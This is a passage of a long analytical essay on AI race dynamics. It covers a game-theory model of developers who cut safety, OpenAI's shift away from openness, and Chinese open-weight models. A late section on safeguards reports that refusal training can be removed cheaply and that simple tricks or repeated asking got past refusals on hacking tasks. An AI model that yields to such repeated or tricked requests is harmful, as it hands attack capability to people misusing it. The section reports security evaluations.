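To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. Han, Pereira and colleagues had already applied this approach to AI in *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, developers who skip safety work move *v* times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability *r*.

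Suppose the final prize is so large that nothing else matters. If everyone is unsafe, each developer earns *v*(1 − *r*) times as much per round as when everyone is safe, so all of them are better off safe if *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so imitation favours safety only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). When *v* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers cut safety even though all would do better by being careful. The experiment's three treatments fall below, inside and above this zone. The experiment's rules lower the first threshold to 13 percent, because playing Unsafe doesn't end the race any sooner.

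The 2019 model had three strategies, and the 2026 model adds the last of these four:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's previous move.

For the first two strategies, the average earnings in tokens follow directly from the rules.

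| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the other, so the game is an assurance game.

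The conditional strategies make it harder to stay safe. A player facing Always Safe can choose Unsafe once, gain half a step, and play Safe from then on. In a nine-round race at the 90 percent level, this raises expected earnings from 59 tokens to about 99, with a 10 percent risk of a setback. Always Safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy in any of the three treatments.

Copying also lets a single unsafe move affect the whole race. If a Conditionally Safe player meets a copier who opens with Unsafe, each repeats the other's last move, so they take turns playing Unsafe until the race ends. Two copiers who open with Unsafe play it every round, while two Conditionally Safe players stay safe throughout.

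In the model's equilibria at 10 and 60 percent, both players choose Unsafe throughout. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be Conditionally Safe. Against an Unsafe opponent, a Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it loses the race but avoids the setback. Safety is the equilibrium at 90 percent partly because losing this way earns 16.6 tokens on average, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start.

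The model's predictions don't fit the data well. Pham and colleagues report that at the main setting, where players copy success closely and rarely experiment, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent in the three treatments. Participants chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The model places almost the entire drop between the 60 and 90 percent treatments, where behaviour didn't change. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer by adding more random behaviour and fitting the amount to their results. They also chose the four strategies after seeing how participants played. The model explains clearly how unsafe play could spread, but it is weak evidence that unsafe play spread that way in the experiment.

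### What the results mean for capability transparency

The experiment can't show whether capability transparency makes a race safer or more dangerous, because every pair could see everything. A direct test would hide progress from some pairs and compare their choices with those of the rest.

If people who see that they are behind do take more risk, showing everyone's progress would make laggards more reckless. It might also make leaders more careful, since in the situation where the effect appears, the form of the regression implies that a step ahead lowers the odds of Unsafe play by the same factor that a step behind raises them. Total unsafe play might then hardly change. A more careful AI leader would be valuable because the leader is the most likely to build a dangerous system first. But a reckless laggard could overtake it, or cause a disaster without overtaking anyone.

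In the earlier models with known capabilities, a developer far behind had little reason to cut safety. Participants in the experiment couldn't withdraw or try less hard, so the experiment couldn't show whether a large gap would make people give up. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, finds that information about the state of an innovation contest can make laggards put in less effort. If an AI developer responded that way, learning that it was far behind could slow the race.

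Safety transparency looks more promising here, because participants responded more to their opponent's last move than to the gap between them. Participants who saw a careful move were more likely to be careful in return, as in the high-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But showing developers what their rivals are doing would also let unsafe behaviour spread.

### Small stakes, two players and private risk

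The prize was worth £2, and choosing Unsafe earned less than 3 pence extra per round. People may take risks with sums this small that they would not take with a company, or they may care less about winning than an executive would.

Real AI races also have more than two competitors. In the 2019 model, adding developers enlarges the dilemma zone and eventually eliminates the high-risk zone, where safety wins without regulation. A larger group is more likely to include someone reckless, who then wins. Pham and colleagues tried races with three to five players, using language models instead of people. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84 percent of the time when leading and 87 percent when last. Neither model became steadily more unsafe as the number of players grew. It is unclear how well such models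 follow the game. Another small model the researchers tested recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

The most serious limitation is that the risk was private. An Unsafe winner could lose their own earnings, but the setback never hurt the opponent. In a race that could end in a shared catastrophe, a laggard would have a reason to hold back even if it expected to lose, since losing would no longer protect it from the harm. But it would also bear only part of the harm it caused, which would give it less reason to hold back. Han and colleagues found that sharing the setback among the competitors leaves their thresholds unchanged when the prize is large and close, but the experiment didn't test whether people would behave the same way.

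## OpenAI's founding plan to share its work, and its retreat

OpenAI began as an attempt to make AI safer by sharing it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "I think the answer is almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

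These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Each side had reasons to release the emails that helped its case, so the record is partial.

### The public statement and the private plan

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit whose researchers would be free of financial obligations. It would strongly encourage them to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release, which called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely".

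The founders mainly feared that one company would control AI, and they had in mind Google, which owned the laboratory DeepMind. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, said in March 2016 that distributing AI widely might help because many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check".

The founders privately put limits on sharing from the start. Altman wrote in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. In his reply to the founders, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, accepted that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore start "being less open" as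 it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". According to OpenAI (2024), Musk replied "Yup".

In answers he drafted for a Wired fact-checker, Brockman similarly wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology.

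### Bostrom on what sharing does to a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the founders' idea in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017. He thought almost any kind of openness would do some good in the near term, but he expected the long-run effects to depend on what developers share.

| What developers share | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Existing tools spread faster and cost users nothing | A closer race, with less room for caution |
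| Science | Probably faster progress | The same closer race |
| Data | Much like code, with added privacy problems | Much like code, but many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good, if sharing them doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities | Good, because others can plan | Mixed: better preparation, but possibly a worse race |
| Goals | Good | Good, because rivals have more reason to trust one another |

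If a law or custom forced every developer to be open, companies might invest less because they could no longer profit from their ideas, which could reduce the gain in speed from sharing science. A single laboratory that chose to share would probably speed up progress, especially if it worked on basic research.

Bostrom's main worry was that sharing would shrink the leader's head start. Developers differ in algorithms, data and computing power. If everyone has the same algorithms, one of the main sources of a lead disappears, and more developers end up close to the leader.

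A lead gives a developer time for safety work. Bostrom imagines that making an AI controllable takes six months of work, which can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A developer a year ahead can do this work and still be first. If sharing has cut its lead to two months, it has to skip most of the work or let a rival overtake it. The rival may then face the same choice with another developer close behind.

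Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will go ahead without the safety work. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to wait.

The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less effective. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a big lead can accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to improve the safe system or negotiate with others, but a developer in a close race can't.

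In the 2013 racing model, chance determines a team's lead, but a developer can shrink its own lead by publishing its work. If teams know one another's capabilities, the model's formula implies that halving the lead would halve the leader's safety level, unless the lead was large enough to allow full safety.

Sharing might also bring advanced AI closer while safety research lags behind. Researchers would probably publish most safety work anyway, so extra openness would help it less than it would help capabilities work. Bostrom considered this effect fairly weak, because he didn't expect a little more openness to change the speed of AI development much.

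### The case for sharing anyway

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he saw a danger in having many independent powers. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, such as a cheap engineered organism that nobody can contain, somebody will eventually use it unless the world can coordinate. He thought the political effects of a closer race would probably increase existential risk on balance. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. He thought a closer race was easier to defend on this view because each of those people would be more likely to get some of the benefits.

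Bostrom was sceptical of Brockman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw. Competition among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. He pointed out that the existence of many competing humans did little for the other hominid species they once lived alongside.

Outside scrutiny is a better argument for openness. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether those systems are safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may correct that bias, and they may also put more of their effort into safety because they have less to gain from improving the product. A group with exceptionally careful staff might lose focus by letting in less careful outsiders, but Bostrom warned that most groups probably think they are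 exceptional, whether or not they are.

Sharing could also make developers less afraid of losing. If they expect to benefit from AI no matter who builds it, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. In the 2013 model, this would mean lower enmity.

That benefit depends on whether rivals believe the promise to share. Bostrom considered a plan to start open and close later, much like the one in Sutskever's email, which wasn't yet public. One advantage of such a plan is that early publication wouldn't make the final race closer, because research published many years before advanced AI would have spread by then anyway. But a developer that can close whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to sharing advanced AI, so its rivals have little reason to relax. OpenAI's private plan therefore left it free to be cautious later, but gave up much of the reassurance that openness was supposed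 to provide.

### Money, Google and the 2018 charter

The founders soon found that sharing algorithms didn't make them equal to Google. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the minimum computing cluster for a competitive laboratory had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he reported that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its own results. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that Google could copy any published advance and apply it at scale. He added that OpenAI "might in fact be making things worse" by continuing to publish without the means to compete.

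In July 2017, Musk read about Beijing's plans for AI and wrote that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project.

The founding announcement mentioned $1 billion in commitments. In its 2024 account, OpenAI said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, and that it had come to think it needed billions every year. In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, with returns for the first round capped at 100 times the investment.

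OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, after Karpathy's email and before the new company was created. It defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was worried that late-stage development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

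The promise directly addresses the problem of the shrinking lead. When a close rival drops out and helps, the leader regains some of the time it needs for safety work. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified and settle the details case by case, so a leader that slowed down expecting OpenAI to keep its word would have taken a considerable risk.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, inferred from the omission that the company would no longer step aside, and noted its fierce competition with Anthropic and others. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, didn't explain the change, though he wrote that OpenAI was "a much larger force in the world" than before and had to be ready to update its positions. He expected periods when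 the company would need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint slowdown, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stepping aside.

### GPT-2: holding back for fear of misuse

In the charter, OpenAI also predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. The company cited this passage ten months later, when it announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it feared people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI published a much smaller model and a technical paper, but not the training code, the data or the weights of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

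Critics accused OpenAI of raising an alarm without enough evidence. EFF, a digital-rights group, wrote that the release strategy "could have been much better", whether or not withholding the model was right, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that faking media had never been so easy.

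OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. But another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 had been "misplaced", but that the company had learned from it to release systems step by step and draw lessons from each release.

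The delay probably did little to preserve a lead. OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could reproduce the model, and other groups released larger ones before the nine months ended. The delay had some influence on others. OpenAI's six-month follow-up lists two organisations that also held back large models, Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute.

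### GPT-4: holding back because of competitors

OpenAI still described its next model, GPT-3, in a long research paper. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it stopped explaining how it had built its best system. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Sutskever was franker about which of these reasons mattered more. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, reported that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy its work quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, when models were more capable. Fortune (2023) quoted another interview from that week, in which he said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out,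 we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI answered that people could "call it shut on 'Open' AI", because a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training data. Musk went further in his 2024 lawsuit, claiming that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest investor (Fortune, 2024). His emails weaken the charge that closing the science broke the founding agreement, because they show that in 2016 he accepted the plan to do so. They don't establish whether OpenAI stopped sharing its science for the reason given in that plan.

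OpenAI was more open about safety than about engineering. With the technical report, it published a long account of GPT-4's dangers, its safeguards against them and the limits of those safeguards. It had brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for risks. OpenAI also discussed the risk that releasing GPT-4 would speed up the AI race. Partly for this reason, it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch. It had also asked forecasters how its release choices might affect the acceleration, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI disclosed the risk but launched the model without the further delay.

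The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to understand progress. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how documentation of the later models became scattered across launch posts, model pages and safety reports. Researchers often can't tell whether a model improved because of better techniques, better data or a bigger training budget. This matters for capability transparency because each cause gives rivals and governments a different reason to expect the next advance.

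### gpt-oss: a partial return

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. It said it wanted to widen access to AI and give developers an American alternative built on democratic values. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

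Critics saw a commercial motive. The Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted developers worldwide with its open-weight model that January, and Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* asked whether the move away from openness had been unnecessary and even bad for business. Critics also objected that the training data stayed secret.

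OpenAI could act on both its stated motive and its commercial one without giving away its lead. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and did not release the weights. Bostrom's argument therefore applies only weakly to gpt-oss, which could help developers further behind catch up but gave OpenAI's closest rivals little they didn't already have.

OpenAI now shares its best models by giving people access to them without releasing the weights. Altman's 2026 principles call for putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", mainly as a service that the company runs. This fits Sutskever's 2016 explanation of the company's name. It lets more people use AI, but OpenAI still controls the models and can change the terms of access.

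### Did openness fail?

OpenAI's early years give little support to the idea that openness calms a race. The company published most of its research, and its rivals were fairly open too. Bostrom observed in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work. Yet OpenAI's founders still raced. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was "obviously making major progress". Seeing a rival's progress seems to have made him more anxious to catch up.

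But OpenAI tested openness under easy conditions, with systems far weaker than the ones its founders feared. The founders never committed to sharing advanced AI, and almost from the beginning they planned to stop sharing the science before they built it. No group of developers agreed to share the gains or let outsiders check their safety work. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a binding arrangement of that kind would work.

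There is stronger evidence that OpenAI gave up openness because of the race than because of safety. Sutskever's explanation that GPT-4 was kept secret because of competition is especially persuasive, since safety would have been a more flattering reason. The emails from 2017 and 2018 also support it, as they show worries about Google, China and the cost of computing power. Safety did play a part, most clearly with GPT-2, and the founders had expected it to be the reason for closing, but by Sutskever's account competition became the reason first. Competition can also push companies towards openness, as it probably did with gpt-oss, while Meta has moved in the other direction and closed its best models. Rivals can't take much reassurance from a company's openness if it shares only while sharing serves its interests.

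Nobody knows whether the race would have been worse if OpenAI had published everything about GPT-4. Bostrom's reasoning suggests it would have been, because rivals could have caught up sooner. But secrecy hasn't given the company a comfortable lead, and rivals' frontier releases are now typically a week apart. Founding OpenAI may have affected the race more than anything the company later published or withheld. Altman and Musk feared a race that Google would win, and responded by adding a competitor that intended, in Sutskever's words, to "have the best AI results each year".

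## Chinese open-weight models since DeepSeek R1

OpenAI stopped publishing its best models long before those models came close to the AI its founders feared. Since January 2025, several Chinese companies have published the weights of models only months behind the frontier. These releases are the best real-world evidence so far on whether open access calms a race or speeds it up, though nobody can know what would have happened if the same models had stayed closed. The situation also differs from the case that worried Bostrom, in which a leading developer shares its work and loses its head start, because the leaders have kept their best models closed while companies trailing them have shared theirs.

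### The releases

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It was roughly comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. A week later, the chip-maker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value, and press reports blamed R1. OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models within months, and DeepSeek then updated R1 and nearly caught up again, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

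R1 changed what people thought Chinese developers could do, but according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They think the open models of summer 2026, by contrast, can do much of the programming and other multi-step work that companies pay Anthropic for.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot AI followed in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls the largest open model yet. Companies that publish weights usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't rebuild these models from scratch.

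### How far behind they are

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's test score, find a closed model that scored about as well, and count the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test, one of which is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

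The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may slightly underrate them.

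Estimates for other skills vary. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3's hacking ability than AISI found for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

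| Open model | Released | Tester | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | General | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | AISI | Network attacks | 4 months |

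Kimi K3's ranking against other models depends on the test. Within a day of its release, it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for building web pages, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a test of exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, those models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

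The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays steady, because leaders sometimes improve a great deal in a short time. In spring 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and in July it was unclear whether open models would match them. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had broadly held. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the leaders' real lead may be larger.

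### Why the followers keep up

Sharing helps Chinese developers learn from one another. DeepSeek made its 2025 models cheaper to run by refining a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Other developers adopted the approach, and Kimi K3 uses it too. US officials had worried about this kind of borrowing when the best open models were American. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* noted that leading laboratories had already built similar models on the design of Meta's Llama 2. The agency thought such borrowing could speed up global competition and weaken American controls on chip exports.

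But Chinese developers can't download the closed American models they are chasing. They may be learning from those models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to pass on some of its abilities. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. They cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

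It is uncertain how much distillation contributes to Chinese developers' progress. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot credits its own engineering and says it raised computing efficiency by 250 percent for Kimi K3. Both explanations may be partly true. If Chinese developers mostly copy, an American slowdown would soon slow them too, but if they mostly rely on their own research, they could take the lead within months of American companies stopping. Neither way of catching up depends on open weights, since a company could distil a rival's model and keep the result to itself.

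### Lower prices and pressure to hurry

Open models are much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Xinhua reported that Kimi K3 cost a third as much as Fable 5.

Low prices could make the race less intense, because being first is worth less if nearly everyone can get a good model for very little money. So far, being first looks as valuable as ever. Cloutier et al. put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion in August 2026, after a summer of strong, cheap open models. Many customers evidently still pay extra for the best model.

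The same prices could also make the leading companies hurry. If an open model matches each advance about five months later at half the price or less, a company has about five months to profit from that advance before it needs a new one. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it has changed how fast the leaders work. They already release frontier models about a week apart, so an open rival five months behind probably adds little to the pressure they put on one another.

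Better evidence of pressure on the Chinese side comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos. When Anthropic revealed the model's hacking ability, it worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so knowing that such a model existed was enough to spur its rivals, as Sputnik spurred the United States.

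### Access and dependence

Chinese open models have spread widely. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads, and Xinhua reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers have published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in one November week and were the most used for the 29th week in a row. That is still a small share of all AI use, since China alone processes more than 500 trillion tokens a day.

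Governments without a frontier developer of their own have also used open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. It reports that 40 of the language-model projects disclose their method, and 23 of those build at least partly on existing open weights. In Singapore, for example, a national AI programme adapted Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia. Such countries can have useful AI without entering a race.

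Those who adopt Chinese open-weight models may still become dependent on China. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries, which also left buyers needing other Chinese products. The comparison is limited because nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded, as AISI points out, and any company with the hardware can run it. But users may still depend on the developer for the next version, and those who lack the hardware have to rent it. Running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

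Experience with a model can also keep customers from switching. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer whose customers get better at adapting its model the more they use it. If this experience helps little with other models, customers may stay even when a rival's model is open and cheap.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix weaknesses. It loses those powers once it publishes the weights. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can often undo with further training. The House committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

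Users may not need to retrain GLM-5.3 to get past its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks never worked on Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have an interest in the result. But AISI found much the same in other open models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, the testers got around the refusals by asking again.

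Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and his co-authors consider similarly strong at building complete cyberattacks. The delay gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools. But one company's caution can only delay attackers' access when another company soon publishes a comparable model. The release of GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, since they can use it too.

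Z.ai was aware of the danger. It announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that the delay achieved little.

Serious misuse may already have begun. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case illustrates how someone outside the AI race can use a published model to do harm, but one case can't show how much harm open weights cause overall, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without them.

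### What bond markets did

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines whether investors react differently to open and closed releases. The study covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It tracks interest rates on US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. A regression separates the average movement around each kind of release from the general trend.

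Over that period, rates on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference, 0.27 to 0.30 points, is statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). The evidence for the rise alone is weaker (*p* between 0.04 and 0.08). When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two movements cancelled out.

Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese, so either difference, rather than openness, might explain the pattern. Björkegren therefore split the releases by the model's score and distance from the frontier, and the open releases by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these factors made a consistent difference. Björkegren also compared the results with those from 5,000 random sets of dates. The contrast between open and closed releases held up, but in some versions of the analysis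 the rise around open releases was within the range that chance could produce.

Even if long-term interest rates do rise after open releases, the reason is unclear. In theory, these rates rise when people expect either great abundance or human extinction, because saving for the future is less worthwhile in both cases. The increase could therefore reflect hope or fear. It could also mean that many companies will borrow to adapt open models and buy the hardware to run them. Under any of these explanations, the increase would not show whether developers will take less care.

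The data are also limited. With 47 releases over roughly 700 trading days, a typical day falls into the windows of about two releases, so the method depends on their effects being additive. It also depends on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bonds. The sample leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai and ends before the strong open models of 2026.

### The American response

Americans who defend open weights often argue in terms of the AI race. On 24 July 2026 a coalition of AI developers, cloud companies and open-source groups published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used in US military systems. It also argues that open weights increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial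 for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules against open models would let other countries take the lead in them.

Meta, once the main American publisher of open weights, had already moved away from releasing them. It gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. That July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and by 2024 it counted nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people can use only through Meta's apps and paid service.

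The model by Xu and colleagues suggests how a company might make such a change for commercial reasons. When customers' experience does little to tie them to a developer, the developer does best by being fully open and charging high fees while it can. When the ties are stronger, it restricts openness to make switching to a rival harder. When they are very strong, it can partly open up again and charge less, because customers will stay. The model shows that a company can open and close its models without changing its view of the risks, though it doesn't prove what Meta's motive was. In the same model, a law that requires full openness can backfire, because the developer may raise its fees so much that customers use AI less.

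Before the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, proposals circulated to forbid the release of the most powerful weights. Özcan and her co-authors prefer a tiered system, in which developers could publish a strong model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 about open models with hacking skills close to the state of the art.

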